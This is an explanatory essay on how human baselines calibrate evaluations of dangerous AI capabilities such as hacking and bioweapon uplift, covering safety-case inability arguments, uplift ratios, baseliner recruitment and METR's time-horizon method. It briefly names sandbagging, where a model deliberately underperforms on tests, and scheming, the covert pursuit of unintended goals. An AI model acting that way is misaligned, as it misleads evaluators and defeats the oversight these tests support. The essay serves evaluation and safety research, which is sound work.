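# Using human expert and novice baselines to calibrate tests of dangerous AI capabilities

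## What a human baseline adds to the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability

AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Having a model do the harmful work itself would be reckless, so they give it safe stand-in tasks and count how many it solves. To interpret that count, they need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks.

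The same score can support different conclusions about a model, depending on how people do on the same tasks. Suppose a model solves 3 of 20 hacking tasks. If people in their first year of security work solve 15, the model is well behind beginners. If specialists with ten years' experience solve 2, it is ahead of almost anyone who might misuse it. If no person has solved the other 17, some of them may be broken, and failing those wouldn't show that the model lacks the skill.

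Developers rest safety claims on scores like this one. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries use safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) still treats them as an aspiration for AI. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) illustrated the kinds of argument a safety case can contain with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or a credible head of security might vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). The robber might also be an infant who can't walk yet, which illustrates the inability argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful work, or help with it, even with every safeguard removed.

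*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes between direct and indirect inability arguments. A direct argument shows that the model fails at the dangerous action itself, while an indirect one shows that it lacks a skill the action requires. Hacking exercises mostly support indirect arguments. The threat task is the harmful real-world work, and the proxy task is the safe, gradable exercise that stands in for it.

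In Clymer and colleagues' account, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways to cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out those plans either. The developer trains the model on demonstrations of the tasks and shows that it still fails. This argument uses no human baseline, and for a weak enough model none is necessary. For example, one of their sample proxy tasks is to set up an account on an online labour marketplace. A model that can't do that will not be able to support itself by working online, however well or badly people do at the task.

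A cut-off for partial success is hard to justify without a human baseline. Another of their sample tasks is to answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development correctly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has written its own open-ended biology questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a score of 38% on them for people with doctorates or equivalent experience. On a set that hard, a model could score 45%, miss the cut-off, and still beat the specialists.

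### From a feared attack to a pass mark

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains where such a cut-off should come from, using hacking as an example. The template starts from the broad claim that a hypothetical model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and splits it into narrower claims until a test result can support each one.

The narrowing begins with risk models, each of which combines a threat actor (a person or group who might carry out the harmful work), a method and a target. The paper's running example is a "technical non-expert", say a data analyst or engineer with little or no knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. This person uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure such as energy or water supply. Goemans and colleagues want developers to examine at least the easiest risk models,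 because they reason that an AI that can't enable the least sophisticated attacks probably can't enable harder ones.

The template's proxy tasks are two suites of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. A CTF is a security exercise in which the solver has to find a "flag", usually a random string hidden in the target system. The solver either finds it or doesn't, so a computer can grade the attempt.

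In the example, the developer has to rule out that the AI raises the technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". This is one of seven levels on a scale that ends at a well-resourced nation state. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, and the category also includes less-skilled hackers for hire and opportunistic criminals. Each test suite therefore needs a score that marks where apprentice-level performance begins.

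Goemans and colleagues argue that the threshold is adequate only if it separates levels of performance that correspond to real usefulness for attackers. This requires "accurate baselining of the unaided performance of different threat actors". Evaluators should know how a technical non-expert and an apprentice would each do on the suite with only internet search.

If evaluators guess how skilled humans are instead of measuring it, an overestimate makes a model look safer than it is, and that error carries into the safety case's conclusion. Suppose, as an invented example, that apprentices can solve 11 of 20 tasks, but nobody has measured them and the evaluators guess 16. A non-expert who solves 13 with the model's help then counts as safely below apprentice level, despite having outperformed the apprentices. If the evaluators had guessed 6, they would have raised a false alarm when a non-expert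 solved 7 with the model's help.

Goemans and colleagues call experiments the ideal way to set the threshold, but also accept experts' estimates of how each kind of actor would score. They acknowledge that experiments have limits, since the motives and constraints of people in a study may not match those of attackers, and they conclude that a lack of reliable human data makes an inability case less credible. They also warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to pick tasks at which the model happens to do badly. A human baseline partly guards against this by exposing a suite that is too hard for people as well, but it can't expose a suite of tasks that people find easy and models find hard for some incidental reason.

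AISI now sorts its CTFs into similar levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, and that the best models averaged 50% two years later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 this Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. The labels make these percentages easier to interpret, but their definitions vary. An apprentice has less than one year of experience in AISI's trends report, but one to three years in Goemans and colleagues' definition.

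### The premises of the inference

Written out, the step from a failed test to a safe model looks like this:

1. Practitioners succeed at the proxy tasks.
2. The model fails them.
3. The threat task needs at least the skill that the proxy tasks demand.
4. The evaluators gave the model a fair chance to show what it can do.

Therefore the model lacks the skill to carry out the threat task. "Practitioner" here means anyone who does this kind of work professionally, including apprentices, although Goemans and colleagues use the word only for people with three to ten years' experience.

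Strictly, the conclusion follows without the claim about practitioners, which may be why that claim is so easy to leave out. But it gives a reason to believe the claim about the threat task. A model's failure on the proxy tasks is more reassuring when less skilled people can solve them. If people with a year's experience solve most of the tasks, and the feared attack takes at least that much experience, the model's failure is reassuring. But if only a handful of people in the world can solve them, a model could fail every task and still be dangerous, because plenty of real attacks need less skill.

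To test whether practitioners succeed at the tasks, evaluators recruit some, time them working without AI, and work out how far a small group's results apply to the whole profession. Evaluators have often done only part of this. AISI reported in May 2026 that it had timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates, which it says could be too high or too low.

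As a last step, evaluators compare the model's result with the baselines to judge whether it fails. Since "fails" here means "scores below people", that judgment is only as reliable as the human scores. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, which is an AI's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The open weaknesses it lists include noisy human baselines and a comparison that reverses on two of five tasks. It argues that there is a strong case for removing the inability branch altogether and relying on control.

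For hacking, this premise is already false of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken through AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Clymer and colleagues had rated the scalability of inability arguments "weak" in 2024, expecting that generally useful systems would also pick up dangerous skills. Developers can still make the argument for weaker models, and for threat tasks at which even the strongest models fail.

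The hardest claim to support is that the threat task needs at least as much skill as the proxy tasks. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, break it into three assumptions: the evaluators have thought of every capability that could lead to the harm, their tasks cover all of them, and the tasks are realistic enough to predict behaviour after release. Evaluators can probe the claim by comparing the study's conditions with those of attackers, who may have private data and far more money. They can also check whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for models, because a model with an unusual mix of strengths might cause the same harm by a route no person would take.

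*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that scores on a proxy task should predict scores on other, similar tasks before anyone extends the proxy results to a dangerous task. The out-of-sample R² should be above, for example, 0.25, meaning that the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction. This is a modest standard, and meeting it still leaves the dangerous task itself untested.

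*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Evaluations observe behaviour on specific tasks, while the safety claim is that a capability is absent. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, the review argues that when nobody understands a system's inner workings, behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes decision to deploy it. A better human baseline doesn't answer this objection, because it can establish how much skill a task takes but provides information only about the task and the people who tried it, not about the model.

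The last question is whether the model had a fair chance to show what it can do. A model may fail because the evaluators prompted it poorly or gave it bad tools, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators test for this by improving the set-up and checking whether the score changes, which it often does. AISI spent two weeks refining one model's scaffolding, meaning the instructions, tools and software around it, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13% of the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt) to reach a 25% success rate. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, which a model scoring just below the apprentices would lack. They say the developer should show that the model also fails at easier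 versions of the tasks, so that a later improvement in scaffolding won't be enough for it to pass the original ones.

### Weaker than a practitioner, or no help to a novice

All of this concerns a model working alone. Safety cases often need a different conclusion, that the model cannot raise a novice to practitioner level, and people confuse the two. Even the template from Goemans and colleagues makes them easy to confuse. Its risk model is about uplift, the improvement in people's performance from access to an AI model. But its example of a claim that evidence can support directly is about the AI system's own score, that it did not beat the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability discovery suite. The template connects the two through the choice of evaluation set-up, which can be an automated test, an automated test with a human overseer, or an experiment in which people use the model.

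Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish the claims by asking every study to test three conditions: people alone (with search engines and other ordinary tools), the AI alone, and people with the AI. They then compute two ratios. The uplift ratio U is the score of people with the AI divided by the score of people alone. The synergy ratio S is the score of people with the AI divided by the higher of the other two scores.

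In the earlier example of 20 hacking tasks, apprentices solved 11 and technical non-experts solved 2. A model that solves 8 by itself is below the apprentices. When non-experts use the model, they catch some of its mistakes and it supplies knowledge they lack, so together they solve 12. U is 12/2, or 6, and S is 12/8, or 1.5. The model performs below practitioners on its own, but it can raise a novice to practitioner level.

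A model can also do better alone than non-experts do with its help. A stronger model solves 15 alone, but non-experts who consult it through a chat window misread its advice and solve only 7, so S falls below one half. In a trial, these novices would still fall short of apprentice level. A developer who relied only on that trial would miss the danger, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model and let it work unattended. Goemans and colleagues want automated tests alongside human trials for this reason.

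The uplift ratio is also incomplete, because it doesn't show whether novices using the model have reached a higher skill level. In the chat-window example, U is 3.5, but the novices still score below the apprentices' 11. If novices had solved 9 alone and 12 with the model, U would be only 1.3, but they would have passed the apprentices. When novices alone solve nothing, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, whatever level the novices have reached. A claim that a model raises people from one level to another therefore needs a fourth measurement, the unaided score of people at the higher level. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group who had only the internet. This is strong evidence of uplift, but without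 specialists' results on the same task, it doesn't show how close the non-experts came to specialists.

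## Choosing whose performance to measure

Evaluators need scores from apprentices to claim that a model is weaker than an apprentice or that it can't raise a novice to that level. Evaluators generally can't recruit actual threat actors, so they recruit people who resemble them in some respects. The evaluators' conclusions about the model hold only relative to the people they recruited.

Evaluators usually start with a developer's safety policy, which may describe the attackers the developer worries about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects these descriptions from twelve developers. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while the novice in G42's policy has only introductory experience of biology. Microsoft's policy on hacking mentions a "low-skilled actor" but doesn't explain what such a person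 can do. The term could cover both a teenager who has never written a program and a network technician, who would get very different scores. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. The coding company Magic gives the most detail, and an evaluator could recruit from its description of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing on an attack.

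Zhang proposes describing every threat actor by six attributes. Evaluators can recruit for two of them, technical sophistication and prior knowledge of the field, because these are traits of the person. The other four, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time, are circumstances that evaluators have to provide or say they haven't provided. For example, one of the attacker tiers that Zhang takes from RAND, a research organisation, is a single person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Such people are easy to hire, but few studies would pay them for that long.

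AISI's levels for cyber tasks are closer to recruitment criteria, because most of them set a type of attacker beside a length of career:

| Level | Background | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | High school to university education and some technical skill, but little or no knowledge of security | Data analysts, engineers |
| Apprentice | One to three years of professional security work, with at least university-level knowledge of security | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals |
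| Practitioner | Three to ten years of professional security work, or a specialism in one area | Ransomware developers, analysts in security operations centres |
| Expert | At least ten years, with deep knowledge of several areas of attack and defence | Veterans of the field |

These definitions come from the glossary of AISI's trends report. The conflicting figure for apprentices, less than one year, is in the report's summary.

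The practitioner threshold also depends on whom an evaluator can recruit. An evaluator can't hire ransomware developers but can hire analysts from a security operations centre, who watch an organisation's network for intrusions. Both groups count as practitioners, but the analysts work in defence, and their job may never have required them to write an exploit. If they do badly on a suite of exploitation tasks, the threshold will be too low, and a model can cross it without matching the ransomware developers that the threshold was meant to represent.

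The skill level chosen has a large effect on how hard a task looks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives solving times for the same CTFs by skill level. On one of them, beginners took 3 hours on average, intermediate players 1.7 hours and experts 37 minutes. But the intermediate players' times had a standard deviation of about 2 hours, more than their average, so a label like "intermediate" is a poor guide to how long any one person will take.

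### People who already know the system

Two equally skilled people can take very different times on a task if one of them already knows the system. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measured this using work from one of its internal code repositories (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). It took five recent issues (bug reports and requests for changes) and split one into two, making six tasks. METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, had outside contractors attempt the work, and ran three models from 2024 at least five times on each task.

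Maintainers graded the solutions as they would grade a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into the code. A change that they could merge as it stood scored 1, and one with trivial flaws scored 0.75. A change that needed small corrections before merging scored 0.25, and one that needed a fundamental rewrite scored 0. For four of the tasks there are times from both groups:

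| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Average score of OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that can't find a file | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 1 | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

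The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio, on the statistical task, is probably an underestimate, because after almost two hours the contractor's change still wasn't fit to merge.

The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. On METR's main set of tasks, o1 succeeded about half the time when the work took people 39 minutes. If the maintainers' times were the right measure of difficulty, o1 should have done well on these four tasks, since three of them took maintainers five minutes. It averaged 0.43, which is more like what one would expect on tasks of an hour or two. The clearest example is adding the comments, which took a maintainer no more than five minutes, yet the three models together scored almost nothing in 31 runs.

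The experiment had only four comparisons, all from one repository, and the agreement may be partly a coincidence. The contractors lost time because they didn't know the tools and techniques in use. The models could use these, but did poorly with the wider context of a real codebase. A task that needs little context but involves many tools the contractors don't know might slow them down without slowing a model.

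Even so, the gap is big enough to change a safety decision. At these ratios, a job that takes a maintainer half an hour would take a contractor between two and a half and nine hours. If a developer has promised extra safeguards once its model can do two-hour tasks, a model that can do this job would be past the threshold by the contractors' times but well short of it by the maintainers'.

The appropriate times depend on the threat actor. Someone breaking into a company's network from outside has to work out how it fits together, much as the contractors did. A disgruntled employee is more like a maintainer. RAND puts insiders and cybercrime syndicates in the same tier, but a baseline for one would be a poor estimate of the other's performance.

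Familiarity with the code seems to matter most on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues also had contractors attempt a few tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software issues. Its annotators had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four tasks with estimates under 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two with estimates of one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimate. Six tasks are only suggestive evidence, but the pattern makes sense if learning the code takes about as long for a short task as for a long one.

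The people who set the times for METR's main tasks lack the background knowledge an ordinary employee would have, which makes the tasks look longer. This effect should be smaller than on METR's pull requests, because METR designed most of the main tasks to need little context. But these people are also unusually able compared with ordinary employees, which makes the tasks look shorter. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

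### Ordinary adults, all of humanity, or specialists

Everyone in these studies had some technical background. Researchers measuring how close AI is to general human intelligence often choose a much broader group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind framework covering ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI. The AI's result on each faculty is the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

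Random sampling works well for comparing an AI with ordinary educated adults, but badly for testing dangerous specialist skills. If one adult in 1,000 can solve a hacking task, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing nobody who can. A model with an apprentice's skills and a model that outperforms every professional would both score around the 99th percentile, yet a safety case depends on the difference between them.

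Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use an even broader group, the population of the world, but keep the top of the scale informative by measuring how rare an ability is. If p is the share of humanity that would succeed at a task, the task's level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in 100,000 can do is at level 5. This could be a useful number for assessing misuse. About 80,000 people alive could do a level-5 task, and a model that did it for anyone who asked would greatly increase the number of potential attackers.

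Nobody can test a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues have language models estimate p. They start from published results on school and reasoning tests. For each question, they give a model the text, the success rate of the group that took the test, and descriptions of that group and of the world population. The model then predicts the world population's success rate, allowing for factors such as age, access to education and how much people forget after school.

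There is no true world figure to check these predictions against, so the researchers gave the language models the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted results. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted results, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse on TIMSS.

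The levels also mean different things for different abilities. A language model first assigns each question a level from written criteria, and Romero and colleagues then find the base that fits the estimated success rates. The base is about 5 for knowledge and about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material a task involves). Level 5 therefore corresponds to about one person in 3,500 for knowledge and one in 33 million for volume. These figures are a weak basis for judging how many people could build a pathogen, because they are extrapolated from tests on which a sizable share of people succeed, and because attackers are not a random sample of humanity.

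An inability argument needs a comparison with people who do the relevant work, usually working specialists. Evaluators may also want scores from less skilled groups, to see where a model falls between them, and then every group should take the same tests. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* illustrates why. It uses scores from earlier studies to put average people, skilled generalists, domain experts and top performers on one scale with AI models. With all the tests included, average people came out more capable than domain experts, because they had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people and were hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. The groups fell into the expected order only after the researchers removed eight of the 38 tests, and most groups still had only two to four scores.

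### Who counts as an expert

Two scores in that collection show how much depends on the definition of an expert. Both come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the question's field got 81% right. Those with the same level of training in another field got 22%, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so a doctorate alone evidently doesn't make someone an expert for this purpose. Scores can also vary among experts in the right field, as another such group, recruited by OpenAI, got 70%.

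*SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, gave each baseliner tasks from subfields they know. About three quarters of the baseliners hold doctorates. AISI has a looser criterion for its chemistry and biology questions, and gives at least four years in biosecurity policy as an example of experience equivalent to a doctorate. Someone with that background may understand the risks of a pathogen very well but be unable to explain why a cell culture died, so a baseline that includes many such people would be too low for questions about laboratory technique.

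Years of experience are the easiest criterion to check. *GDPval* (2025), a test based on work from many occupations, required the professionals who wrote its tasks to have at least four years of experience, and they averaged 14. But someone can work in security for ten years without ever attacking a system. The US standards agency NIST describes a seven-level scale for the cybersecurity workforce, SFIA, that emphasises practical skill and work experience over academic knowledge or time in the field alone.

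A screening test measures skill more directly. *Xpertbench* (2026) required the experts behind its tasks to have at least three years of practice, pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task. Screening baseliners this way changes the group. If half the people with three years' experience fail the exam, the baseline represents only the more skilled half, and a claim about "practitioners with three years' experience" is no longer accurate. The resulting threshold is too high, which makes a model look safer than it is. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting how many people failed the screen, or by testing some of them too.

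Preparation has a similar effect. For *TasteVal*, a test of how well models choose and interpret AI experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks. They paid each participant to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before starting. This makes the comparison fairer, since the model has read most of the literature. But a prepared participant is a better stand-in for an attacker who can study the target first than for an opportunist.

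### The best performer or the typical one

At least two experts attempted each TasteVal task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best attempt as the baseline. One reason to do this is that people often fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that some of METR's baseliners lacked the right expertise and others gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities, perhaps from boredom or an interruption. METR's payment scheme also encouraged people to abandon a hard task and earn more on the next one. Averaging in such attempts would make people look less capable than they are.

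Using the best expert attempt as the baseline also makes a claim of superhuman performance more convincing. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched TasteVal's expert baseline with less than half the computing time for experiments. Because that baseline came from the best expert on each task, the model would presumably have beaten a typical expert by a wider margin.

Measuring against the best performer is reckless in an argument that a model lacks a capability, because the model may still outperform most people. Suppose five apprentices attempt 20 tasks and solve 6, 8, 9, 11 and 17, and a model solves 12. The model falls well short of the best apprentice, but it exceeds the median of 9 and beats the other four. Similarly, Opus 4.8 came out slightly below TasteVal's baseline, at 0.84 times the best experts' efficiency, but it could easily be better than a typical expert.

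The best result also depends on how many people try. If each expert has a 30% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two experts and 83% with five. An evaluator could therefore raise the human score, and make a model look weaker, by recruiting more people of the same skill. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring an AI to match the highest score in their sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They use the 99th percentile instead, which a study with five baseliners is too small to estimate.

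Even in work on misuse, there is good reason to look at the best unaided result when estimating what attackers can already do, because a criminal group will give the job to its most skilled member and one success may be enough. That reason doesn't justify requiring a model to outperform most apprentices before treating it as having an apprentice's skill.

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the best baseliner's time on each task, and then only the worst, and report that their results were largely robust to these changes. But their main result is how fast AI is improving. If every task time tripled, every model's time horizon would triple too, and the rate of improvement would stay the same. A developer who has to decide whether one model is below a fixed threshold needs to know how the whole group performed, because the same change could move the model across the threshold.

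## Timing people and turning their times into a difficulty scale

When a model passes some tasks and fails others, evaluators need to know how hard each task is, and a group's overall score on the set doesn't show that. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Kwa and colleagues describe the procedure, which used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by baseliners (people who attempt a task to help measure its difficulty).

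The shortest tasks are 66 single-step questions that take seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench that take eight hours each. People spent nearly all the hours on HCAST and RE-Bench, at about four and a half hours per attempt. METR uses the results to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

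### Running a timed attempt

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. Where partial scores are possible, METR sets a target score for baseliners, and a model's run counts as a success if it reaches the same target. METR also has at least one person complete each task to guard against broken ones. Many of these people were METR staff, so their attempts don't count towards the baseline.

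METR tries to give each baseliner tasks in their own field. Baseliners work in the same computing environment as the model and, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, generally have the same instructions and tools. If they had a debugger that the model lacked, they would finish sooner, and their times would make the task look easier than it was for the model.

METR asks baseliners to work as fast as they can. It pays them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating the other baseliners' times. It records their screens and audio so reviewers can check for cheating, and discards attempts with problems such as using forbidden AI tools.

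On short tasks, the measured time depends heavily on which activities are counted. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore contain less than three minutes of work on the problem itself. METR's usual set-up would have added more time to the questions that take seconds than answering them required, so METR built a separate web page for these, where the clock starts after the general instructions and stops when the person chooses an answer.

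RE-Bench instead fixes the time and measures the score. Baseliners had eight hours to do as well as they could, and the average score from attempts of seven to nine hours became the target for models. Nobody fails to finish, but people who score below the average miss the target, so an "eight-hour task" here is one that many experts would fail in eight hours.

### From minutes to a chance of success

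METR summarises the times of the successful attempts at each HCAST task by their geometric mean. For three people, this is the cube root of their times multiplied together. If they took 40, 90 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is 86.5 minutes, while the ordinary average is 103. People's solving times tend to differ by ratios, with one person taking twice or four times as long as another, and a single slow person raises the ordinary average a lot. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' performance better than the ordinary average does.

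The formula that connects a task's human time to a model's chance of success is

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where p is the predicted chance that the model succeeds, t is the task's human time, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It gives almost 0 for large negative numbers, almost 1 for large positive ones, and exactly one half for 0. When a task's human time equals the model's horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%.

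With logarithms in base 2, the difference between them is the number of doublings that separate the task from the horizon. The average slope on METR's original tasks was roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A model with that slope and a horizon of 60 minutes would have these chances:

| Task's human time | log₂ h − log₂ t | Multiplied by β | Chance of success |
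|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −4 | −2.4 | 8% |

Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. If a doubling multiplies the odds by less than 1.28 for most models on a benchmark, METR considers human time too weak a guide to difficulty and excludes the benchmark from its main analysis.

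The baseliners' results determine t, so METR only has to estimate h and β for each model. It ran each model about eight times per task in the original study and now runs it six times. It then picks the h and β that best fit the successes and failures. METR weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n so that groups of similar tasks don't dominate the fit. Nine crossword puzzles, for example, count as much as three unrelated tasks.

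The formula contains only the difference between the two logarithms, so any consistent error in the human times carries over to the horizon.

The same curve gives horizons for other probabilities. For an 80% chance of success, a task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which for this model means 12 minutes instead of 60. That agrees with Kwa and colleagues' results, in which 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. But METR (2026) warned in a January note on the method's limitations that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at easy tasks. If a developer's safety threshold uses the 80% horizon, a model could therefore move away from the threshold because it had become more capable.

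Low success rates are also easy to misread, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. METR tested this with GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an 8% chance applied independently to every attempt at a 16-hour task, ten attempts would produce at least one success more than half the time. But an 8% success rate might instead mean that the model can do about one such task in twelve every time. That would be poor support for an inability argument if the one task resembles the feared attack.

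A time horizon also doesn't directly measure how long a model can keep working, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It doesn't limit the size of a job that divides into independent pieces, either. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Checking thousands of servers for the same known flaw could take a person months, but a model with a one-hour horizon might be able to do all of it.

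The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that difficulty for models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. People spend much of their time on the shorter tasks reading instructions, which may partly explain this.

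### What the failed attempts would add

Baseliners succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the questions that take seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. (An appendix to the paper gives about 460 attempts instead of 558, which would still mean that more than a third failed.) METR excludes failed attempts when it calculates a task's time.

One reason is that estimating how the chance of success grows with time on each task would be expensive, because it would need many more attempts. The other is that many of the failures come from boredom, interruptions and mismatched expertise, which don't apply to models. If a machine-learning engineer gives up on an unfamiliar security task after an hour, the failure may have more to do with how METR assigned the task than with how hard it is.

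But a failed attempt still shows that the person would have needed longer than the time they spent. Statisticians call such a time censored. Suppose that two more people try the task that others solved in 40, 90 and 180 minutes, and both give up after eight hours. METR's method would still rate the task at 86.5 minutes. Counting each failure as 480 minutes, the minimum, raises the geometric mean to 172 minutes, so the true figure must be at least that.

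A statistical model can estimate the typical solving time from both successful and unsuccessful attempts. Kwa and colleagues found that people's times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The log-normal curve that best fits all five attempts puts the typical solving time at about 4 hours and 15 minutes, three times METR's rating. Five people are far too few to make that estimate reliable, but it shows how much counting only the successes can understate the solving time.

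Early failures are harder to use. Suppose a fourth person joins the three successes but quits after 20 minutes. Counting that person's time as 20 minutes, the least it could have been, lowers the geometric mean to 60 minutes. This is a valid lower bound, but it is useless because the successes alone already suggested a longer time. A log-normal fit would give such an early exit little weight, but it assumes that people don't quit because they can tell they would be slow, and METR's payment scheme encouraged people to quit for that reason. To correct for this, an evaluator has to record why each person stopped as well as when.

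Leaving out people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter, so the model's horizon looks shorter too and the model seems less capable than it is. For an inability argument, this is an error in the dangerous direction. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the bias and expect it to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a measured horizon of 90 minutes would become 115 to 132 minutes, so the correction could move a model past a two-hour limit.

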